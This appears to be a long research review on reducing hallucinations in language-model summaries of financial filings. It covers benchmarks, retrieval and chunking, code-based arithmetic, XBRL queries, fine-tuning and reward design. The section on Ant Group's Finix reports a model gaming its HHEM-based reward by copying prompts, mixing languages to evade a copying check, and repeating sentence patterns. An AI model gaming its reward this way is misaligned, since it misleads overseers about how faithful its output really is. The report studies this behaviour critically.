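The accuracy figures for Opus and Carbon follow from their hallucination rates and main scores. Argon's limit follows from its main score, which was at most 46, the third-best score. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra probably at least matched the 68% accuracy of the older Claude Fable 5.1.

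The last column matters more to a user than the hallucination rate, which ignores how often the model is right. A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 22% of all questions (0.32 × 0.70). With 50% accuracy and a 10% rate, the share is 5%. It is also 5% with 90% accuracy and a 50% rate, but that model would be far more useful. A model that can answer few questions correctly may still have a very low rate because it declines most of them. In an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

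Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Opus answers more questions correctly than Carbon, so it scores higher if errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1 per error, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Opus about −90, assuming neither changed its behaviour in response. The models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the gap.

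A new model version can guess much less often without being much more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but that was on a revised set of questions, so it may not be a step back. Developers' own figures can differ far more. OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the company was clearly measuring something different.

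### Saturn's test of financial advice

In a September 2026 test, chatbots got personal-finance questions wrong 57% of the time. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes how Saturn, a British technology firm, asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. The 57% is an average over 17 models because Saturn left out one that its developer had retired. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, failing 39% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst among the free models, failing 82% of the time. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the average failure rate was 88%. *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that the rate was as high as 99% for some models.

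These rates count true but incomplete answers as failures, so they are not hallucination rates. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Omissions accounted for at least 55% of the failures, invented rules for 6.1% (about 3.5% of all responses), and out-of-date guidance for 2.3%. A model that declined to answer would presumably fail too, so this marking encourages guessing as much as an ordinary accuracy test does.

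Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software to more than 750 financial advice firms, whose human advisers compete with chatbots. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at a marking scheme that counts incomplete answers as "mistakes". The test is a useful warning to consumers but weak evidence about summaries of filings.

### When the source lacks the answer

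AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test a model's memory, but an analyst is more likely to give a model a filing and ask for something that isn't in it. If the analyst asks why Tarnbrook's revenue grew and the release gives no reason, the model should say that.

The incentive to guess remains when a model works from a supplied text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that ordinary marking rewards a guess whenever a search fails to find a confident answer. But the task is different, because the model has to detect that something is missing from the text rather than assess the limits of its own memory.

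The few available comparisons suggest that a model's ability to decline when it doesn't know a fact is a poor guide to its ability to decline when a text lacks the needed information. On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost never declined, and gave a wrong answer to 97% of the questions it failed to get right. Yet when Hu and colleagues removed the necessary figures from financial texts, o4-mini invented a number in only 21.5% of cases, among the lowest rates of the 11 models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a number in 18.9% of cases, although Jackson and colleagues classed a version of it among the less reliable models on AA-Omniscience. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since the SimpleQA prompt did not mention declining. Jackson and colleagues also warn against applying their categories to other settings.

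GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), so it rarely admitted not knowing a fact. But when it had documents to work from, in Luo and colleagues' investment memos, a third of its contradicted claims wrongly stated that the company had not disclosed something. A firm that chose a model because it readily answers "not disclosed" could get more of these errors.

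A model writing a summary can usually abstain from a single claim. Vectara's answer rate counts whole articles that a model declines to summarise, but a bank would normally prefer a summary that leaves out one doubtful figure to no summary at all. A separate checker can also abstain, as VeriFin does when it lacks the evidence for a verdict. Some tests now reward leaving out doubtful claims. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

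A bank can measure both kinds of error on its own filings by removing a figure from some documents, leaving it in others, and asking the model the same question about all of them. The documents without the figure show how often the model invents one, and the rest show how often it wrongly reports that the figure is missing. The bank can then weight the two errors by how much harm each would do, as the threshold rule does.

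## Preparing the source and moving arithmetic out of the model

When a model reports that a filing doesn't contain a figure, the figure may be in the filing but not in the prompt. A 10-K, the annual report that a US company files with the SEC, is typically 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026). Because of this length, many systems give the model only parts of the report. A program converts the file to text, cuts the text into passages, and searches for those that match a question. Each of these steps can lose or distort a figure before the model writes anything.

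### Turning the file into text

Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, followed this process through a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The report's tables are as dense as those in a 10-K. Their converter sometimes put a decimal point in the cell below its digits, so an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100. Errors of magnitude affected only 11 rows, or 0.09% of those with numbers. But the detached decimals were almost all in two statements, so a question about either statement was much more likely to get a wrong answer.

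A detector that uses the same converted text will not flag the 1100, so a firm has to catch the error earlier, for example by checking that the converted columns still add up to their printed totals. The choice of converter also matters. Tamang and colleagues rejected one that had put thirty table rows into a single cell.

### Keeping figures with their labels

Financial tables often state the unit and the year once, at the top. If a program cuts the text every 2,000 characters, a passage may contain a row of figures without either. In the Gujarat report, the unit was typically 13 lines above the figure. Some tables were in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so a figure without its unit could be misread by a factor of 100.

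Tamang and colleagues wrote a program that searches up to 200 preceding lines for the unit and year and copies these labels into each passage. The table shows the share of passages containing figures that lacked each label.

| Passage length | No unit, plain cutting | No unit, labels copied | No year, plain cutting | No year, labels copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 characters | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
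| 2,000 characters | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 characters | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

Copying the labels almost eliminated missing units in the longer passages, but more than a quarter of passages still had no year. Some tables ran over many pages and gave the year only at the start. A program that recognised when a table continued from the previous page could probably copy the year to the later pages.

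Labels also make passages easier to find. In *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Guttal, Magotra and colleagues (2026) kept each row of a spreadsheet whole and paired every value with its field name. The first result in a keyword search was then right for 75.4% of queries, up from 36.6%.

The benefit of attaching headers to each value depends on the table. *Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (2026) attached the full path of row and column headers, such as "Revenue, Industrial, 2026". For tables with several levels of headers, human ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when each table was turned into a single passage. The two methods tied on simple tables. In *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Statistical Tables* (2026), a model extracted facts from statistical tables. Repeating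 the headers raised its score from 0.40 to 1.00 on a five-column table of company revenues, but lowered it from 0.47 to zero on a 66-column table of child mortality.

Bad cuts can also separate related prose. For example, one passage may end with "See Note 12" while the note is in the next. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a system that cuts only at line breaks and starts each passage with the last 300 characters of the one before. This overlap helps when a sentence runs across a cut, but not when a passage refers to a note that is, say, forty pages away.

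### Finding the right company, year and page

Companies reuse much of their wording from year to year, so a search for Tarnbrook's 2026 margin could easily return a passage from 2025. Kobeissi and Langlais measured such failures in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026), using 150 questions from FinanceBench, a 2023 benchmark about company filings. Their vector search compared each question's embedding with those of the passages and returned the top five passages. It found the right filing for 88% of questions but only 34% of the relevant pages. When they restricted the search to the right filing, it found 60% of the pages.

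This restriction takes almost no effort to apply when a bank already knows which filing it wants to summarise. *VeriFin* restricts its search this way, and *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for financial questions, filters by company, section and latest filing. But the filter should use the period in the question, since the latest filing is the wrong one for a question about an earlier year.

A developer can also train the search to tell similar passages apart. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, trained their search on passages that differed in period, metric, company or level of detail. Removing this component lowered their system's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points.

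Many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which looks for the question's exact words and gives more weight to rare ones. In theory, keywords distinguish "operating income" from "operating expenses", while vectors recognise that "sales" means revenue. The results are mixed:

| Test | Measure | Keyword | Vector | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobeissi and Langlais | Relevant pages found | 7% | 34% | 23% |
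| Tamang and colleagues | Correct answers | 51.0% | 15.7% | 29.4% |
| Shu and colleagues | Correct answers, with calculation in code | 67.9% | 70.1% | 72.4% |

In the first two tests, the combination did worse than the better method alone. Both used a formula that considers only a passage's rank in each list:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016. One that comes tenth in both scores 2/70, or 0.029, so it ranks higher. If one method is poor, its bad results can displace the other's good ones. Shu and colleagues describe a different formula, which weights the vector score at 70% and the keyword score at 30%.

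The Gujarat result comes from only 51 questions about one document, and vector search reached 35.3% after tuning. Even so, keyword search probably works better within a single filing, where the user can often guess the name of the row, than across many. A bank should test each method alone on its own documents before combining them. More elaborate search may not be worth the cost. Tamang and colleagues built an agent that searches the report and chooses which lines to read. It answered 58.8% of the questions correctly, not significantly better than keyword search, at almost three times the cost.

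*Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) reports larger gains on banks' financial statements. Adding context to passages, changing the embeddings and re-ranking the results raised retrieval accuracy by 38.8%. Answer accuracy rose by 34.4%, but the tests also included a reasoning model, so better retrieval may not account for the whole increase.

### Summarising section by section

Some models accept a whole 10-K, which avoids retrieval, but they may miss information in the middle. One remedy is to summarise each section separately and then combine the summaries. 10-Ks suit this approach because they have standard sections, called Items, such as Item 1A for risk factors and Item 7 for management's discussion.

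No published test seems to isolate the effect of this method on errors in summaries of filings. Shorter inputs should help, since hallucination rates in Vectara's ranking tended to rise with article length. But a model given one section at a time can't connect a fall in revenue in Item 7 with the loss of a customer in Item 1A, and combining the summaries can add new errors.

Finding the sections can also go wrong. Each heading in a 10-K appears twice, once in the table of contents and once in the body. An early version of *FinVeriQA* chose the wrong one for NVIDIA's risk factors and returned 40 characters. A later version chose the heading with the most text after it and returned 114,916 characters. A summary of the original 40 characters might have been faithful to them, but it would have missed every risk.

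### Errors that survive perfect retrieval

Models still misread figures even when they have the right page. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 US companies. For 875 of the questions, the prompt contained the page with the answer and two other pages. The model had to give the figure, the page and an exact quotation containing the figure. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 82.7% right and the worst got 17.1%. Average accuracy across the ten models was 79% for current figures in the main statements, but only 46% for segment figures and 41% for numbers in prose.

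A program rejected answers whose quotation was not on the page or did not contain the figure, but 944 wrong answers from the ten models still passed. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right row, and 13% were for the wrong item. For example, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct row for a change in Bank of America's derivatives over nine months but gave −2,874. The correct figure, 3,145, was in the next column.

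Asking the model to try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. Some models found a quotation to fit their wrong figure. Turning on reasoning cut the number of wrong answers that passed from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 110 to 61 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Nandula suggests also making models quote the column header and the unit, which would address the two most common errors. Larger models probably need this less, since the best ones in FAITH copied about 96% of single cells correctly.

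### Selecting before writing

Another way to limit errors is to choose the facts in one step and write the prose in another. In extract-then-write, a model or program first selects figures or sentences from the source, and the model that writes the summary receives only that selection. For Tarnbrook, the selection might be a list of five figures, each with its segment, period, unit and original sentence. A person can check this list much faster than a finished summary. The summarising model would also not have to find Medical revenue in the release, although it could still invent a reason for the growth.

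Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, tested a related method in August 2026. They let a model write several summaries of the same source, split them into sentences, and had a program choose the best sentences up to a fixed number. The selection therefore came after the writing, and from the model's own sentences instead of the source's. In its general form, the program maximises:

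Σ uᵢ − α · Σ Rᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the chosen sentences, and uᵢ combines how well sentence i covers the source with how well the source supports it. The second sum runs over pairs of chosen sentences, and Rᵢⱼ measures how much sentences i and j repeat each other. The weight α sets the penalty for repetition. The program puts the chosen sentences in source order and doesn't rewrite them, since rewriting could introduce new errors.

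The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on news. MiniCheck is a detector that measures how well the source supports the summary. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the summary shares with one written by a person. Higher is better for both.

| Source | MiniCheck, before | MiniCheck, after | ROUGE-1, before | ROUGE-1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single articles | 76.0 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 26.4 |
| Several articles on one subject | 60.5 | 83.2 | 38.8 | 32.2 |

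The fall in ROUGE-1 suggests that the selected summaries leave out things a human writer would include, though different wording also lowers the score. Human readers still preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary one in 26. They rated the selected summaries higher for relevance but slightly lower for coherence.

The gain in support is probably smaller than it looks, because the program chose sentences using automatic scores similar to those used in the test. Wang and colleagues also didn't test financial text, where omissions can matter more. A summary that leaves out a breach of a loan agreement can be faithful and still mislead an investor. A bank using this method could require items such as debt and changes in guidance to be included, whatever their scores.

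### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to use only the supplied passage. Vectara's prompt does this, yet several leading models still hallucinated in over 10% of summaries. *Fin-RATE* uses a stricter instruction, which tells the model to copy every number exactly and show each step of a calculation. Neither source compares results with and without its instruction, so they don't show how many errors these instructions prevent.

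Prompts can change how a model behaves, as when GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining factual questions. The closest evidence for summaries comes from *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), which found that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithful output by up to 30%. Part of that reduction may come from making fewer claims. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, cutting a summary from 20 claims to 13 would lower its chance of containing an error by about 30%.

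### Letting a program calculate

A language model can choose the right inputs for a calculation and still write the wrong result. A program doesn't have this problem. The model writes down the inputs and the formula, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. For Tarnbrook's operating margin, the model might write:

```
operating_income_q2_2026 = 53.6
revenue_q2_2026 = 412.0
margin = operating_income_q2_2026 / revenue_q2_2026 * 100
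```

The program returns 13.0. If the model had used last year's revenue, the program would have returned 13.8, the same error as in the bad summary. But the program shows its inputs, which a finished sentence doesn't, so a reviewer would see 388.7 next to the label for 2026 and could correct it.

Shu and colleagues compared the approaches on 1,147 questions from FinQA, a benchmark based on the earnings reports of large US companies. With combined keyword and vector search, DeepSeek-V3 got 59.4% right when it answered directly, 66.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 72.4% when it wrote a program. Programs were 5.5 to 6.5 points more accurate than written reasoning with each of the four search methods tested. Removing programs from the full system lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

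They also report that arithmetic errors fell by 88%, from 208 to 25. But this compares the full system with a much simpler one, so the programs may not account for the whole drop. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) reports a more direct result. One model planned the solution and another turned the plan into code, which corrected 91.7% of the first model's calculation errors.

Moving arithmetic into code doesn't correct a wrong formula. In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, operating expenses rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years. A model that wrote out its reasoning halved the total percentage growth and got 6.45% a year, but the compound rate is about 6.25%. A program using the same formula would also return 6.45%, although the paper presents this as an arithmetic error that code eliminates.

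Code also doesn't correct bad inputs. In another example, the system needed Asia-Pacific's share of revenue but found a total revenue of $4,892 million instead of the correct $4,731 million. Dividing the region's $1,283 million by the wrong total gives 26.2% instead of 27.1%. Of the full system's 266 remaining errors, 79 involved extracting the wrong data and 77 involved combining tables, while only 25 were arithmetic.

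### Querying tagged figures directly

XBRL can avoid many extraction errors because each tagged figure is labelled with its concept, period and unit. The model identifies the company, concept and period, and a program looks up the value, so the model doesn't have to read a table. This makes wrong units and wrong columns, the most common errors in Nandula's test, less likely, although the model can still select the wrong period.

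Filings also record which lines add up to which totals, giving each line a weight of +1 or −1. *VeriFin* can use these relationships as formulas, so the model doesn't have to supply them. Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025, for example, were research and development of $34,550 million plus selling, general and administrative costs of $27,601 million, or $62,151 million.

Queries can also filter and sort, which similarity search can't do reliably. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) gives the example of finding the ten cryptocurrency companies in a given city with the most share capital.

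Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, tested a similar approach with 500 questions and a database of company figures that analysts had checked. With reasoning on, access to the database raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 70.8% to 89.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 69.2% to 90.6%, compared with web search alone. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 19.8% to 90.8%, but its larger gain is weak evidence of the value of structured data, because its search tool showed only snippets of web pages and the model often stopped without answering.

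Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and they drew the questions from it, so it contained every answer. They also didn't compare using the database with reading the right filing. Their test probably shows what a good database can do under favourable conditions. Writing the query can also introduce errors. In *FinStat2SQL* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained to write database queries about Vietnamese financial statements was right 61.3% of the time.

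Giving a model the raw XBRL file is less reliable than giving it a tool that looks up facts. In *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4o tried to calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets from such a file. It wrote a program that searched for periods by date, but the file identified them by serial number, so the program found nothing.

XBRL also has gaps and errors. The SEC requires it for financial statements, so a query may not find a figure that appears only in management's discussion. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) notes a high error rate in preparing XBRL filings. If a company tags a figure wrongly, a query will return the wrong figure every time. Comparing the tagged value with the printed table would catch some of these errors.

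### How far scores have come since 2023

Early tests of language models on financial facts gave poor results. In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) asked models to explain financial terms and recall past share prices, and concluded that the models hallucinated seriously. They tried four remedies: examples in the prompt, a different way of choosing tokens, retrieval, and having the model write a query for a separate tool. Current systems often combine the last two. Also in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo answered only 29 of 150 FinanceBench questions correctly. The benchmark's source documents average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

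FinanceBench scores are hard to compare because researchers mark the answers differently. The marking instructions in *RIT-RAG* (2026) accept 1.2 in place of 1.23. Kobeissi and Langlais allow a difference of about 3%, so a summary that gave Tarnbrook's revenue as $420 million instead of $412 million would be marked correct. There also seems to be no published FinanceBench score for the leading models of autumn 2026.

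Newer tests suggest that the best models now answer roughly nine in ten simple questions about company figures correctly if they have good passages (Spörer) or a good database (Kim and Huang). Longer analyses remain much harder. In *FrontierFinance* (August 2026), models could search filings and the web and use a calculator. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, met 49.2% of the marking criteria on average and made 23% of its tool calls to the calculator. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 30.5% and made only 1% of its calls to the calculator. However, GLM 5.2 met 42.8% and made only 7% of its calls to the calculator, so low calculator use explains at most part of Gemini's lower score.

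## Training and decoding for faithfulness

A firm might fine-tune a model on financial text so that its summaries read more like an analyst's. Hu and colleagues tested finance models, but their results did not show whether such training helps or hurts. In September 2026, Li and Liu tested one model before and after fine-tuning, and the training made it invent figures in most of its summaries.

### Fine-tuning that made summaries worse

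Li and Liu trained one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial prose, such as summaries and lists of risk factors. They trained another on the same examples plus 2,000 calculations and 500 questions about finance and accounting. Each version then summarised 240 short texts, 80 of them from real 10-Ks.

A program checked the summaries for invented content at Li and Liu's three levels, ordered from easiest to hardest to detect: amounts with a currency, amounts without one, and implied quantities such as "stable debt levels". The table shows the share flagged at each level.

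| Training | Examples | Currency amounts | Other amounts | Implied quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial prose | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial prose | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Prose, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version's currency amounts, but its results tables give 90.8%.

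The original model made even fewer errors than the first row shows. The program flagged 15 of its summaries for currency amounts (6.3%, slightly more than the published 5.4%), but Li and Liu attribute 14 of these flags to real amounts that the model had copied correctly. Most of its flagged implied quantities were also faithful paraphrases. For the trained versions, the last two columns probably understate the errors. When two people checked a sample, the program had missed almost half of the errors they agreed on at each of those levels.

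The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no amounts, where any amount in the summary had to be invented. The original model invented an amount in 1 of the 120 summaries, while the version trained on 1,000 examples of prose did so in 116.

Many of the invented figures recurred across companies. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the version trained on 1,000 examples of prose, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those by the version that also learned calculations. Neither appeared in any summary by the original model. In one example, the source gave 142% growth in data-centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The prose-trained version reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income. It had apparently learned that a financial summary contains certain kinds of figures, and it supplied them from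 memory.

In a small test with ten texts per task, training on prose lowered the model's score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5. A developer could easily have missed this problem, because the model's score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 and its score for risk factors rose from 3.6 to 4.4.

### Did the calculations make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations increased hallucination, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their counts of summaries with a flagged currency amount show where the increase occurred:

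| Source text | Number | Original | Prose (1,000 examples) | Prose, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Real 10-K, no amounts | 40 | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Real 10-K, with amounts | 40 | 14 | 36 | 34 |

The whole increase came from synthetic texts that contained amounts. On the real excerpts, 62 of 80 summaries from the version trained on calculations were flagged, compared with 72 of 80 from the version trained only on prose.

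The version that learned calculations was also trained on more examples, 3,500 instead of 1,000. To separate the two effects, Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of prose. The control's hallucination rate was 64.6%, compared with 90.8% for the version that learned calculations, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the quantity. But in all 27 of the synthetic cases Li and Liu inspected, the control repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left little room for hallucinations. This repetition makes the 26.2-point gap between the two versions look larger, although Li and Liu say it does not affect the gap.

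They also trained a version on calculations alone, which got 32% of 50 test calculations within 1% of the right answer, compared with none for the original. They did not include this version in the summary test, although testing it would have been the most direct way to find out whether learning arithmetic makes a model invent figures.

The harm from the prose training is much harder to dismiss, but the evidence comes from one small, old model and one set of synthetic examples. Such training may harm larger models less, or it may lead them to invent figures that are more plausible and harder to spot. Li and Liu also didn't trace the memorised figures to particular training examples. Training summaries that contain unsupported figures are a plausible source, since Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most of the human-written summaries they checked.

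A firm can test for this failure with little effort by asking a fine-tuned model to summarise unrelated companies' filings and counting the amounts that recur across the summaries. Li and Liu treat any invented figure that appears in more than 10% of summaries as a warning sign.

### Rewarding supported claims

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend directly on whether the source supports each claim.

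Yin and colleagues, at Ant Group, used this approach for answers based on retrieved financial documents. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into four-part units (entity, metric, value and date) and checks every unit against the documents. No one has to write model answers by hand. The faithfulness reward is:

r_f = exp(−η · min(errors, γ))

where η sets how quickly the reward falls with each error, and γ is the number of errors beyond which it stops falling. A model could earn this reward by saying very little, so a second reward is 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The total is the average of the two.

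Yin and colleagues don't give their values for η and γ. With an illustrative η of 0.5 and γ above 2, the rewards would be:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Enough units? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, enough units | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two errors, enough units | 0.37 | 1 | 0.68 |
| No errors, one unit too few | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two errors, one unit too few | 0.37 | 0 | 0.18 |

As the middle rows show, an answer with enough units always scores above 0.5, however many errors it contains, while a flawless answer one unit short scores exactly 0.5. This holds for any η and γ because the faithfulness reward never reaches zero. A model that leaves out one doubtful figure can therefore score worse than one that guesses it. Counting only supported units in the second reward would remove the incentive to guess.

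In Yin and colleagues' comparison, a graded reward that falls with each error led to higher faithfulness scores and more stable training than an all-or-nothing reward for a flawless answer. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight contain at least one error, the all-or-nothing reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from them. With η set to 0.5, the graded reward gives an answer with one error 0.61 for faithfulness and an answer with three errors 0.22.

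Two models were trained on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,461 questions about stocks and 2,000 questions about stocks, funds and the economy. GPT-4o scored each answer 100 if it was fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it contained significant errors.

| Model | Stocks, before | Stocks, after | Mixed questions, before | Mixed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
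| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 82.1 |

These are average grades, so a gain of 3.0 points could mean that 7.5% of answers went from partly to fully correct, or that 3% went from seriously wrong to fully correct. It does not mean that 3% fewer claims were wrong. The gains are modest but more credible because the judge that measured them was not the model that supplied the rewards.

The second reward, for completeness, didn't make the answers less faithful. Without it, the faithfulness scores were 0.4 to 1.4 points lower, and the answers contained about a tenth fewer units. On the stock questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 13.4 units before training, 13.5 with both rewards and 12.0 without the second.

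Most errors that remained after training involved missing or wrong dates. Giving the date more weight in the reward might help, as might a program that adds the period from XBRL data.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, tried a different method at JPMorgan. They gave small models pairs of summaries of the same news article, one good and one with deliberate errors, and trained them to prefer the good one. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises:

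loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p_good / p⁰_good) − log(p_bad / p⁰_bad) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a summary, p⁰ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which is 0.5 here, controls how far the model can move from the original. At the start p equals p⁰, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.41.

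To make the bad summaries, a program replaced names and other specific details with false ones, and a language model then rewrote some sentences to add unsupported information. In tests on the smallest model, 77% of the statements in its summaries were faithful when the added information was limited, but only 71% when there was a lot of it. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily altered summary differs from the good one in style, so the model learns the style rather than how to stay close to the source.

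The table shows the share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The middle column is for ordinary fine-tuning on the good summaries alone.

| Parameters | Untrained | Good summaries only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Training on pairs helped the two smallest models most. For the two larger models, it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the measure leaves high-scoring models little room to improve. When Lakara and colleagues applied the measure to summaries that people had marked as free of hallucinations, the average score was only 97%, so the 7-billion-parameter model was already close to the highest score it could realistically get.

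Fine-tuning on good summaries didn't reduce faithfulness at any model size, whereas Li and Liu's training on financial prose did. The texts were news articles, so the same training might still reduce faithfulness on filings, but the result shows that fine-tuning a small model doesn't always make it hallucinate more.

Lakara and colleagues also trained a detector to find a model's hallucinations from its internal activations. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.56 for the 3-billion-parameter model, which they took to mean that more faithful models' errors are harder to detect. A simpler explanation is that the smallest model hallucinated in 76 of the 100 test summaries, so flagging every summary would have scored 0.86, better than the detector. The 3-billion-parameter model hallucinated in only 31, so flagging every summary would have scored 0.47, and the detector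 was more useful there.

### What Ant Group has published about Finix

Ant Group's finix_s1_32b leads Vectara's ranking, but the company does not seem to have published a paper under that name. The closest match is INS-S1-32B, an insurance model that Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built from Qwen3-32B and describe in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. The two models have the same size and similar names, and INS-S1-32B's hallucination rate of 0.6% matches the rate Vectara listed for Finix in August 2025. A summary of a company post, AntTech's *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also credits Ant's insurance team with reaching the top of Vectara's ranking. The models are probably the same or closely related, but this is an inference, and Ant Group has at least one other finance model with 32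 billion parameters built on Qwen3, *Agentar-Fin-R1*.

Zhu and colleagues used Vectara's detector, HHEM, both to reward the model during training and to measure the result. The model repeatedly found ways to earn the reward without writing better summaries, and each time they added another rule:

| Reward or rule added | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| Reward based on HHEM's score | Copied the prompt word for word |
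| Penalty for copying | Mixed Chinese and English, which got past the copying check |
| Requirement to keep to one language | Repeated the same sentence structures |
| Penalty for repetition | No further problem reported |

With all four in place, the measured hallucination rate fell from 2.8% to 0.6%. Scores on general tests hardly changed; they fell 1.8 points on a programming test and 1.2 on a science test, and stayed level in mathematics.

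If Finix had the same training, its lead in Vectara's ranking is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Vectara's detector, HHEM, was used for both the training and the ranking. Some of the improvement could come from wording that HHEM happens to rate as faithful. The copying also supports the suspicion that HHEM gives higher scores to summaries that stay close to the source's wording. The training also included summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which supplied most of Vectara's old test set. Finix did not simply learn the old articles, since it still had the lowest hallucination rate on the new, private set, but that test also uses Vectara's detector.

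AntTech's slightly different account describes a language model as the main judge, with similar penalties for copying and for switching languages. To choose training examples, the team had the original model write many answers to each question. They kept questions the model often got wrong and dropped those that were very easy or extremely hard. The summary gives no error rates.

Some independent evidence supports a real improvement. In a blind comparison on insurance customers' questions, Zhu and colleagues' larger model, with 235 billion parameters, had a factuality rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. Both models had received further training for the task. Zhu and colleagues' model therefore made about 28% fewer errors, whereas the reduction in the HHEM test was 79%. The two reductions aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ,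 but the smaller one is a safer guide to what such training might achieve in practice.

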